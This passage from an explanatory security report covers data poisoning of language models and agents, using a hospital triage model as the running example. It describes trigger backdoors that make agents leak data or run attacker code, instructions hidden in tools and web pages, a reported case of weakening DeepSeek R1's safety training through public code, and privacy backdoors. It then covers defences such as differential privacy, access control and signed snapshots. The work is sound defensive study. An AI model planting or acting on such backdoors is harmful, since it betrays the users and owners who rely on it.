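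If the intruder had instead added an odd phrase to 250 messages and marked them all "routine", the attack would resemble the fine-tuning experiments much more closely, and 250 messages would probably be plenty. Somebody would still have to put the phrase into a patient's message to trigger the attack.

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces contradiction from nearly all of the clean data, and here the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of the training text and compared each model with a clean one of the same design. They found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share $\varepsilon$:

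$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

They prove that if the training error varies smoothly around a well-defined best model, $a$ should generally be 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and the stage of training. The researchers suggest this happens because some of what a model learns comes from rare examples, but they present the link to real language models as a hypothesis. They had to use larger shares than the backdoor studies, which fits the older finding that crude sabotage takes a lot of data.

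### Behaviour that does more harm than gibberish

Poisoning can cause errors that are more dangerous than gibberish because they are harder to notice. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in the Pile, a popular collection of training text, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks.

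The attack needed no trigger, and the clean data presumably contained correct statements on the same subjects. Such a small share may have worked because any one medical topic takes up very little of a general collection of text, so 0.001% of the collection can be a large part of the text on that topic, as with the bleeding messages.

Poisoning can also change the behavior of an agent, a model that acts through software tools. Developers often fine-tune agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of earlier tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted traces in which the agent sent a user's confidential data to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared. Their customer service agent learned from about 4,000 clean traces. With 40 poisoned ones, the attack never worked. With 80, it worked in about 1% of tests, and with 100, in 97%.

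For an agent that browses websites, with about 45,000 clean examples, at least 225 poisoned examples were needed to have any effect, and 454 gave a success rate of 99%. The larger dataset needed more poisoned examples, but they made up a smaller share of the data, so neither a fixed number nor a fixed share fits both results. The two agents did different jobs, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference was due to the amount of data.

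Boisvert and colleagues also found that when 5% of the web agent's data was poisoned, a trigger that read like normal accessibility text worked 98% of the time, while a random-looking string of similar length worked only 8% of the time. The simple model with one weight per phrase cannot explain this difference, since both triggers were missing from the clean data. In both settings, the poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as cleanly trained ones, so their owner would have had no reason to suspect them.

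In these experiments the attacker had access to the fine-tuning data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data, the large collection of text from which a language model first learns. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from about 500,000 poisoned documents. Then they used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The trigger, a file path containing a particular company's name, was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

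The largest model produced the command for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. But Hu and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts at every request and counted a success if any of them produced the command. If all the requests were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would reach 92.7%. Even that lower rate may satisfy an attacker who can wait for many users to meet the trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command.

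A different trigger, an unusual string of characters inserted into unrelated tasks, worked on only 10.5% of requests in the largest model. When the researchers reduced the poison to 2,500 documents with that trigger, the rate fell to 1.4% in a single run. Souly and colleagues got a much stronger result for gibberish with only 250 documents. Their figure therefore applies to a simple behaviour and shouldn't be treated as a general threshold.

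### Does clean training remove a backdoor?

If the hospital keeps fine-tuning the same model on new messages, later clean data may gradually undo the damage. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the attack's success rate dropped almost to zero.

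Training that directly contradicted the backdoor worked faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 below 30%. But a defender has to know what the backdoor does before choosing such examples.

In a less encouraging result, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in customer service and every time on the web. However, poisoned examples had made up 50% and 25% of these agents' original training data, far more than most attackers could hope for. The test shows that a deeply learned backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence that one learned from 100 traces would.

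A separate test applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to a customer service agent trained on data that was 5% poisoned. The share of tasks the agent completed rose from 35% to about 45%, but the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time. The reinforcement learning did not discourage the agent from leaking data, because the reward depended only on finishing the task and the trigger was absent from the training tasks.

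Hu and colleagues gave their models the kind of training developers use to make a model helpful and safe. In the largest model, the backdoor triggered by file paths succeeded 92.0% of the time after fine-tuning on clean examples, 91.3% after training on safety preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler behaviour in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* and got a different result. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured whether the model assigned a higher probability to statements favouring that company. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the bias, and more of it in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

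Size therefore seems to help the attacker in one study and the defender in the other. The studies differed in behaviours, triggers, clean training and range of sizes, so their results don't strictly conflict. One plausible explanation is that general fine-tuning changes how a model talks about companies but not how it responds to a rare trigger. However, that doesn't explain why clean examples without triggers weakened the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

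A defender can't yet assume that training on clean data will remove a backdoor. Even when the defender knows there is one, removing it completely without harming the model is still an unsolved problem, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

### Planting poison without breaking in

Researchers worked out how to poison public training data well before they knew how few documents it might take. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues pointed out that some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired address can change what later users download. They calculated that an attacker could have used this method to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large set of captioned images, for about $60. They also estimated that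 an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Souly and colleagues report that this would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset.

Graf and colleagues studied comment sections, which are spread over many more websites. To avoid spamming real sites, they inserted comments into saved copies of web pages, then tracked the text through the steps developers use to prepare data. About 3.4% of pages had comments. Of the inserted comments, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data.

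At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. Software could automate this, but an intruder with write access to the finished dataset would need only 250 edits.

Attackers can also poison a model without touching its dataset directly, by compromising the agents that developers use to collect training data. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in a tool and in web pages that such an agent used, and the agent's compromised traces went into the training set for another model. After training, the rate at which that model followed the same instructions rose from 17% to 100% in customer service tests and from 41% to 92% in web tests.

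Someone may already have poisoned a real model through public data. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories to weaken the safety training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, and that it worked. Their source is an article he co-wrote, so the claim depends on his own account. He also didn't need to break into any system, so the case provides little evidence about how often intruders poison data.

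### What a hospital and a large developer can conclude

A small organisation that fine-tunes a model should not dismiss an intrusion just because it affected a tiny percentage of the records. In experiments with datasets about the size of the hospital's, fewer than 100 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor. Those experiments assumed that the attacker controlled both the input and the answer in each poisoned example. An intruder with full write access to the hospital's store has that control, but a stranger who can only send in messages does not.

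It is still unclear whether 250 false labels without a trigger would mislead the hospital's own model, but the hospital can investigate this fairly easily. It could change 250 labels in an isolated copy of the data, train a model on the copy and see how it ranks new messages about bleeding. The result would apply only to that attack, but would be better evidence than a threshold from a study of gibberish output.

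A large developer can't rely on the size of its dataset to dilute poisoned documents, at least for simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The most advanced models are much larger and go through many more stages of training, and no public experiment shows that 250 documents would produce a lasting backdoor in one of them. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic safety training. Hu and colleagues did show that an attack can survive safety training, but their strongest results took half a million documents and their largest model had 4 billion parameters.

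The behaviours in these backdoor experiments were also simple, such as switching languages or issuing one fixed command. Banerjee and Aarne worry about a coding agent that would insert subtle weaknesses into American software and leave other code alone. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoning can plant such context-dependent behaviour, and they name malicious code as a particular concern. If poisoning can do this, it might take far more than 250 documents, but a developer whose model writes code for thousands of companies would have much more to lose than one whose model occasionally produces gibberish.

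## How poisoning and privacy loss feed each other

Attackers usually poison a model to change what it does, but poisoning can also make a model reveal other people's data. Someone who can add a few records to a training set may learn about records they have no permission to read. Stolen personal data can in turn make poisoned records more convincing. A false record can also harm the person it describes, even if no data leaks.

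### Working out who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker works out from a model's output whether a given person's record was in its training data. That alone can reveal private information. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has HIV.

The attack is possible because models tend to fit the examples they trained on better than new ones. An attacker who has a copy of a record submits it to the model and looks at how confident the answer is. High confidence might mean that the model trained on the record, or just that the record is easy to classify. To tell these apart, the attacker can train "shadow models", which imitate the real one, half of them with the record and half without. The attacker notes the error $\ell$ that each shadow model makes on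 the record, then compares how likely the real model's error is in the two cases:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{record in the training data})}{p(\ell \mid \text{record not in the training data})}$$

A large ratio suggests that the real model was trained on the record. Unusual records are usually the easiest to identify. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies for AI, warns that models tend to memorise rare or unique classes, which exposes minorities.

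Researchers judge such attacks by the true-positive rate, the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate, the share of other records that the attacker wrongly identifies as training records. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data, and finds half of those 100. With a false-positive rate of 24%, the attacker gets 50 correct hits and 216 wrong ones, so a hit is weak evidence that someone was in the training data. With a rate of 0.05%, there would probably be no wrong hits, and all 50 people identified would have lost their privacy.

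### How false copies expose a real record

Poisoning a model's training data can help an attacker work out which records the model was trained on. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. Without poisoning, an attacker could find half of the targeted training images only with a false-positive rate of 24%. With eight mislabelled copies of each target in the training data, that rate fell to 0.05%. At a fixed false-positive rate of 0.1%, poisoning raised the share of training images the attacker could identify from 7% to 59%.

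The hospital's model shows why false labels have this effect. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the training data includes one patient's message, which nurses would mark urgent. Without poisoning, the model will probably call the message urgent either way, because it has learned from many similar ones. The attacker then adds eight copies of the message marked "routine". If the original is absent, every copy is marked routine, and the best-fitting probability of "urgent" is zero. If the original is present, one of the nine copies is marked urgent and the best fit is about 11%, a difference the attacker can look for.

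Mislabelled copies turn an ordinary record into an outlier. Correctly labelled copies would not help the attacker, because the model would then be confident whether or not it had trained on the original. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, models were more than 99.9% confident in the right label for a picture of a ship before poisoning, whether or not they had trained on it. With 16 mislabelled copies added, their confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if they had trained on the picture and never above 2.4% if they hadn't.

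People with unremarkable records therefore lose the most privacy. For the 5% of images that were hardest to identify, four false copies raised the attacker's success rate from 0.1% to 43%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Images that were already easy to identify became only slightly easier to identify.

The researchers also used poisoning to learn facts the attacker didn't already know. Without poisoning, the attacker could correctly infer the gender of 1% of the women in a set of demographic records. Adding 16 false copies of a person's record raised that share to 30%, with the same low rate of false alarms. They then hid six-digit secrets in the training text of a small language model. The median number of guesses needed to find a secret fell from 9,018 to 230 when the attacker had planted 64 poisoned passages and chosen the text that came before the secret.

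These attackers needed to know a lot about their targets. To test for an image, they needed that image or a similar one, though using a similar one reduced the success rate by a factor of less than 1.6. They also made no attempt to hide the poison. Anyone who searched the hospital's store for identical messages with conflicting labels would immediately find eight copies of one message.

Poisoning does not always increase leakage. *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) found that poisoning aimed at particular records made them easier to identify, while backdoors had less effect. Backdoors probably had less effect because they change how the model responds to a trigger without making most individual records more unusual.

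### Leaks planted in the starting model

The hospital group fine-tunes a language model that somebody else made. In 2024, two groups of researchers showed that an attacker can alter such a model so that it later leaks the data used to fine-tune it. Both called the method a privacy backdoor, although it doesn't need the usual kind of trigger. The attacker never touches the hospital's message store, so comparing the store with a backup would not reveal the attack.

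In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) made language models memorise a set of target records before the victim fine-tuned them. Fine-tuning reinforces the memory of a target record if the victim's data contain it. Otherwise, the model tends to forget the record. In a test close to the hospital's situation, the researchers altered a model trained on medical notes, then fine-tuned it on another set of hospital notes that included invented patients with rare diseases. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker could identify 93.3% of the targeted patients whose records were in the fine-tuning data, compared with 2.4% when the starting model was clean. The altered model's performance did not reveal the attack, because its error on other text after fine-tuning was slightly lower than the clean model's.

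The method of fine-tuning makes a big difference. Many organisations save computing power with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. QLoRA goes further by storing the original weights at low precision. Wen and colleagues tried these methods on a language model with a set of personal details:

| Fine-tuning method | Records identified, clean starting model | Records identified, altered starting model |
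|---|---|---|
| All weights | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| QLoRA, 8-bit | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 1.6% | 4.9% |

The false-positive rate is 1% throughout. The methods that need less computation leaked less but produced models that predicted text slightly worse. Each personal record appeared ten times in the victim's data, which makes it easier to memorise than a message that a patient sent once.

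Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, went beyond membership and recovered whole training examples. They built traps into the weights of the starting model. A trap is a unit that stays inactive for almost every input. When an input $x$ does activate it, an ordinary training step changes the unit's weights $w$ by an amount proportional to $x$, and changes a single further number, $b$, by the same factor. Dividing one change by the other gives back the input:

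$$\frac{\Delta w}{\Delta b} = x$$

The same step changes the unit so much that it never activates again, so later training does not overwrite the example stored in it. An attacker who obtains the finished weights can read the example from them. The researchers recovered dozens of images and sentences this way. An attacker who could only query the model could still tell with certainty whether a chosen record had been in the fine-tuning data.

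This design would work poorly on the hospital's model. It assumes that the victim retrains all the weights, and a trap fails to close if the model happens to classify the captured example correctly. The probability of this is about $1/C$ for $C$ possible labels, or 0.1% for a thousand labels and 50% for the hospital's two. In large models, traps that stay open can ruin the fine-tuning, so the researchers mostly used fewer traps than there were labels. Their altered models also lost some accuracy.

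### What later work has confirmed and limited

The attack in *Truth Serum* requires write access to the training data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says this access is hard to get in practice because developers typically fine-tune on carefully selected private data. That is a fair objection when the attacker is outside the developer's systems, but someone who has broken in may be able to change private data too. A company that trains on its users' conversations also gives some write access to anyone with an account.

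Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied attacks on models fine-tuned with examples that users contribute. Their attacker knows only the general subject of the training data, contributes a few examples and later sees only the model's text. The poisoned examples teach the model to produce a question when asked for one on a given topic, and the attacker hopes it will repeat questions that other users contributed. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of other users' questions that the model reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% in one test and from 1.90% to 5.85% in another. The best filter tested still missed most of the poisoned examples.

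The questions were about mathematics and programming, so the results show a loss of secrecy more than of personal privacy. A question counted as extracted if any of about 40,000 generated texts matched it. Such extraction is serious for a company whose questions are valuable, because even an invented question may be useful to a competitor. A thief who wanted patient messages would also have to work out which of the 40,000 texts were real.

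Older attacks have trouble stealing secrets that are random and unknown to the attacker, such as passwords, according to *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026). Its own attack avoids the problem by hiding in the code that comes with a model. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) found a way to steal such secrets by poisoning the training data, provided the attacker knows the secret's format. They planted decoy records that resembled a real form, such as one containing a social security number, but had random digits. The decoys were designed so that normal training would make the model less likely to produce numbers near the real one. When the model then trained on the real form, it could fit the true number only by memorising it. The attack recovered up to 86% of the secrets from language models. It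 also required a stand-in model with the same design as the victim's, which is easy to get if the victim started from a public model.

The method has spread to systems that answer questions by looking up documents and passing them to a language model. *RAGLeak* (2026) put a backdoor in the language model so that an attacker could extract the documents, and the backdoor survived later fine-tuning on clean data. The tests did not cover every access control an organisation might place on its documents, and such controls could limit what the backdoor can reach.

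*What Really is a Member?* (2025) instead uses poisoning to discredit membership inference. A patient or regulator might use membership inference to check whether a company had trained on a particular record. If the training data may be poisoned, the result is weaker evidence that the record was used or that it wasn't.

### Stolen data as material for poison

An intruder who has copied the hospital's messages knows how patients write, which clinics they mention and what mistakes they make. A real message with two details changed is much less likely to stand out than an invented one, which might be too tidy or use the wrong name for a ward. The intruder can also count how many messages mention bleeding to estimate how many false labels would outweigh the correct ones.

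Stolen data also makes the privacy attacks easier. The attacker in *Truth Serum* needs the target's record or something close to it, which the stolen data would supply. A thief with last year's messages could find out whose records the hospital is still training on. The thief could also train shadow models on the messages, and these models would imitate the hospital's model better than any trained on public text.

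An attacker can use stolen identities to gain access without breaking in again. Someone with a patient's login details can send messages that the hospital would reasonably treat as genuine. Similarly, if thieves have the personal details of the experts who write training data for Mercor's customers, an impostor might pass as one of those experts.

The evidence for this link is mostly indirect. The experiments show that attackers do better when they know more about the data, but no public case shows someone using stolen personal data to write poisoned records. Still, a security team should conclude that an intruder who only copied the hospital's messages has caused a privacy breach and is also better prepared to poison the next month's data.

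### False records about real people

When the intruder marks a bleeding patient's message "routine", the hospital's files contain a false statement about that patient's health, which can harm the patient even if no model is trained on it. A doctor who opens the file next year might see that the patient once reported bleeding and conclude that a nurse thought it unimportant. If the patient complains about a long wait, the hospital may also use the false label as evidence that the wait was reasonable.

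EU law counts unauthorised alteration of personal data as a breach, as well as unauthorised disclosure, so the hospital may have legal duties even if it can prove that nobody copied anything. But the staff who run the model might see a changed label as one of 100,000 training examples rather than as personal data, and treat restoring 250 of them from a backup as routine maintenance. The backup may also contain messages that patients have since asked the hospital to delete.

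Poisoning meant to expose private data can also make a model's predictions less accurate. The eight false copies in the earlier example would let an attacker learn that a patient's message was in the training data. They would also teach the model that messages like this one are routine, so the patient might wait longer for help.

### Does privacy protection stop poisoning?

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, including a poisoned one. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) shows how far this protection goes.

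Let $M$ be a training method that includes some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The method is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D')\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$, often called the privacy budget, sets how strong the protection is, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. In practice, the training program usually limits how far each example can move the weights, then adds random noise.

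Differential privacy protects well against membership inference when $\varepsilon$ is small. If $\delta$ is negligible, an attacker's true-positive rate is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can identify at most 0.27% of the training records, whereas the attack in *Truth Serum* reached 59% without this protection. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one.

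Protection against poisoning is much weaker because the attacker can change many records. Applying the definition once for each of $k$ altered records gives

$$\Pr[M(D')\in S] \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in S] + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

Without the $\delta$ term, one altered record at $\varepsilon = 1$ can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 2.7, and five can multiply it by up to 148. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the intruder's 250 records can multiply it by up to about 12. If clean training had a 0.1% chance of producing a model that ranks bleeding as routine, the attack could raise that chance to 1.2%. A $\delta$ of one in a million would add about 0.1 percentage points.

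That guarantee would be useful to a hospital, but organisations often use much larger values of $\varepsilon$. Feng and Tramèr mention a production system with a value above 8. The next table shows how many records an attacker must alter before the guarantee no longer rules out a 100% chance of failure, assuming that the chance of failure with clean data is 0.1% and $\delta$ is negligible.

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest factor for one altered record | Altered records at which the guarantee becomes empty |
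|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 691 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 70 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 1 |

At $\varepsilon = 1$ with 250 altered records, the factor is a 109-digit number. A probability cannot exceed one, so the formula is correct but sets no useful limit.

An attack may fail even when the guarantee is empty. Ma and colleagues attacked simple statistical models trained with differential privacy and found that the attacks always did less damage than the theory allowed. They could not tell whether the theory was too pessimistic or their attacks were too weak. In one test, they used data on 310 patients and tried to make a model classify a small group with abnormal spines as normal. The attack worked once they had altered enough records, even though $\varepsilon$ was 0.1, which is strict by current standards. In other tests, the attack grew stronger as they altered more records or raised $\varepsilon$,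 as the formula suggests. Their attacker knew the whole training set, which is realistic for an intruder who has copied it.

Loose budgets are also risky for privacy itself. Many developers have accepted a large $\varepsilon$ because ordinary attacks extract much less than the theoretical maximum. Feng and Tramèr found that tampering with the starting model brought the leak close to that maximum. They conclude that budgets above 8 are unsafe unless the developer trusts whoever supplied the model.

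Al Mamun and colleagues found that private training stopped a poisoned model from producing the secrets directly. But an attacker who could see the model's error on any text could still find them by testing many candidates and picking one with a much lower error than its near neighbours. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the finished model, including from its errors, so this result cannot mean that the mathematics failed. If a secret has a million equally likely values and appears in one record, then at $\varepsilon = 1$ the chance of finding it can rise only from one in a million to about three in a million. Reliable recovery would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 14. The attack probably worked because the privacy budgets were loose or the secrets appeared in more than one record.

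### What the protection costs in accuracy

A training method that limits the influence of 250 false records must also limit the influence of any 250 true ones, because it treats both the same way. Suppose that without the hospital's 400 correctly labeled messages from bleeding patients on blood thinners, training has a 1% chance of producing a model that handles such cases properly. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, adding all 400 can raise this chance to at most $e^{4}$ times 1%, or about 55%. A privacy budget strict enough to resist the intruder would therefore make it hard for the hospital to teach the model about a rare emergency.

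Common cases suffer less because the model can still learn from thousands of examples despite the noise, so average accuracy may hide the damage to rare ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that differential privacy may make large models less useful unless developers engineer it carefully. Al Mamun and colleagues report that adding enough noise to stop their second attack significantly harmed the models.

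Tramèr and colleagues tried a less demanding measure, which caps the error that any one example can contribute during training but offers no mathematical guarantee. A mild cap removed most of the advantage that attackers gained from poisoning single images, but it barely affected ordinary membership inference. A much stricter cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 87%, which means nearly 50% more errors.

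The hospital could reasonably use differential privacy with a moderate budget to protect patients' privacy, but it should not rely on it for protection against an intruder who can change hundreds of labels.

### Federated learning and hidden contributions

Suppose the hospital group uses federated learning to train a shared model with four others of the same size, without pooling their messages. A central server sends all five the current weights. Each group trains on its own messages and returns its new weights, and the server averages them:

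$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{n_j}{n}\, w_j$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of messages that group $j$ has, and $n$ is the total. The five groups repeat this for many rounds. No message leaves the group that received it, but the weights can still reveal messages. Wen and colleagues describe earlier research in which a server reconstructed a participant's training images from the updates it received.

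Secure aggregation is a form of encryption that deals with this problem by showing the server only the total of the updates. In a simple version, each pair of groups agrees on a secret random number. One group adds the number to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. Each update then looks random to the server, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds the updates together.

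The server can no longer detect a poisoned update either. Comparing the five updates might reveal one that pushes the model in a very different direction from the rest, but the server has access only to their total. An intruder in one hospital group can therefore poison a model that all five use, and the measure that protects the patients' privacy helps to hide the attack.

Poisoning can also expose private data. Al Mamun and colleagues tested federated learning with one malicious participant, who used only the shared language model to recover up to 100% of an honest participant's secrets. *Truth Serum* examined two parties who train a model jointly under encryption, one of whom poisons its half of the data. The attacker could identify half of the other party's records with a false-positive rate of 3% when it poisoned its data, compared with 24% when it did not. Encryption did not prevent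 this because the malicious party followed the protocol correctly.

One remedy is to require each participant to give a zero-knowledge proof that its update is within a size limit, which keeps the update itself hidden. If the limit is $L$ and all five groups count equally, one of them can shift the average by at most $L/5$ in a round. Producing and checking the proofs takes a lot of computation for a model with billions of weights. An attacker can also stay under the limit and shift the average a little in every round. An honest hospital with unusual patients may exceed the limit.

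With many participants, the server can add up the updates in small groups and compare the totals. If 100 clinics form 20 groups of five, a strongly poisoned update may make one group's total stand out. But each total now combines the updates of only five clinics instead of 100, so the server learns more about each clinic. Larger groups would protect privacy better but make poisoning harder to detect.

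The participants can also divide the server's job between two operators. Each operator receives one part of every update, which looks random without the other part. The two then run a joint calculation that compares the updates without revealing them. This adds computation and network traffic, and if the operators combine their parts, they can read every update. Running the comparison inside a protected area of a processor is faster, but privacy then depends on trusting the manufacturer and on nobody finding a flaw in the chip.

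Differential privacy can help more here than it does inside one hospital, because the training method can treat everything a participant sends as a single record. Altering 25,000 messages at one hospital then counts as one change, just as altering 250 does, and the limit is $e^{\varepsilon}$ in both cases. This works best with thousands of participants, such as phones, because the noise needed to hide any one of them is small compared with the total. With five hospital groups, the noise would have to hide a fifth of all the training data, and the model would probably learn very little.

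For five groups, testing the combined model takes less work. Each group can run it on its own recent messages, including reports of bleeding, and tell the others if it does badly. This reveals no individual update, but it finds only the faults that somebody thinks to test for, and it doesn't show which group the poison came from. The patients of all five groups would still depend on the security of the group that protects its message store least well.

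## Keeping unauthorised changes out of the training data

To keep a model safe from poisoning, an organisation has to limit who can change its training data and notice any change that nobody approved. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) lists ten practices that help with this. The US National Security Agency issued it in May 2025 with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The order matters because an organisation can't protect a dataset it has forgotten about, and digitally signing a dataset does little good if many accounts can edit it.

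### List everything that feeds the model

The hospital group can get most of its list by tracing the routes back from the last released model. It should also note where each item is kept and whether it contains personal data. The list should include nurses' corrections, which are easy to forget because they come from the live system. The NSA wants user feedback to meet the same security standards as other training data.

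A spreadsheet is quick to make but soon goes out of date. A program that records every file a run opens is more accurate, but it misses anything a person does by hand. Because the hospital has only one model, it could start with a spreadsheet and compare it with the files the next run opens.

### Cut write access and require a second person

OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes software security advice, recommends keeping training data in separate areas, each open only to the people who work with it. Engineers may need to read real data without needing to change it. At the hospital, the rights might look like this:

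| Person or program | Messages | Labels | Snapshots | Signing key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | Read | Add new ones | None | None |
| Developers | Read a sample | Read a sample | None | None |
| Snapshot program | Read | Read | Create | None |
| Training program | None | None | Read | None |
| Data steward | Read | Approve corrections | Read | Use |

The database itself has to enforce the rule that nurses can only add new labels. If only the labelling tool enforces it, an intruder with the tool's password can connect to the database directly and change old labels.

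Correcting an existing label should take two people. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this kind of approval for changes to datasets, but warn that many such measures slow developers down enough to discourage their use. Having a second nurse check all 100,000 new labels would double the work, but corrections are much rarer. The rule should cover even small corrections, because exempting up to ten a day would let the intruder make all 250 changes in 25 days. The two people also need separate devices for approval, because LiteLLM's two-person rule failed when one attacker controlled both accounts.

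### Take snapshots that nobody can overwrite

Before each training run, the group copies the messages and labels into a snapshot and trains on the copy. Ordinary storage with a version history protects against accidents, but an administrator, or anyone who steals the administrator's password, can usually delete old versions. Write-once storage locks the snapshot against any change or deletion until a set date. Some cloud services also offer a looser lock that a privileged account can lift. The strict lock protects better against intruders, but it also stops the hospital from deleting a patient's message on request.

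An investigator could use daily snapshots, but not monthly ones, to find the day a label changed. If 100,000 short messages take up 200 megabytes, storing the snapshots would cost little. But each snapshot is another copy of patients' health data that a thief could steal.

### Hash and sign the snapshot

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an intruder cannot adjust a false record until the file's hash matches the old one.

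A single hash for the whole snapshot would show that something had changed, but not what. The hospital can instead hash each message together with its label. For a message with number $\text{id}_i$, text $x_i$ and label $y_i$,

$$h_i = H(\text{id}_i \,\|\, x_i \,\|\, y_i \,\|\, r_i)$$

where $\|$ means joining the items end to end and $r_i$ is a random number stored with the message. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses a random value in this way to hide what a hash was computed from. Without it, someone who had the list of hashes, a patient's message and its number could try both labels and see whether either result was on the list. That would reveal whether the message was in the training data, without any access to the model.

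A hash tree combines these values into one. For four messages, the program hashes the values in pairs, then hashes the two results together:

$$h_{12}=H(h_1\|h_2),\qquad h_{34}=H(h_3\|h_4),\qquad \text{root}=H(h_{12}\|h_{34})$$

If the first label changes, so do $h_1$, $h_{12}$ and the root. A tree for 100,000 messages has 17 levels above the individual hashes. To prove to an auditor that a message was in the snapshot, the hospital supplies the message, its label, its number, its random value and 17 other hashes, which take up 544 bytes. The auditor recomputes the root without seeing any other patient's message. A plain list of hashes would be enough for the hospital's own checks and would take up only 3.2 megabytes.

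An intruder who can change both the data and the hashes can make them match again. A digital signature prevents this. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the root, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature fits the root. Without the private key, nobody can make a valid signature for a different root. The hospital should therefore keep the private key where the pipeline's accounts cannot reach it, such as in a device that signs without releasing the key. The signature should also cover the month and version number, or an intruder could replace the current snapshot with an old one whose signature is still valid.

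Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a standard format for signing these files in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. OpenSSF is an industry foundation for open-source security. The signing program lists every file with its hash, signs the list and saves the signature in a separate file. The list can include weights, settings and datasets, so one signature could cover the hospital's snapshot, preparation scripts and starting model. The scripts need to be on the list because an intruder could change them to swap labels during the run without changing the snapshot.

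The NSA recommends signature methods designed to resist quantum computers, which attackers could one day use to forge the signatures in common use today. This protection matters more for records that people will rely on for many years than for a check the hospital makes two days after signing.

If a program signs whatever the pipeline produces, the signature shows only where the data came from. Before the data is signed, the data steward should look at a summary of what has changed since the last snapshot, including how many labels changed in each direction.

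### Check the signature when training starts

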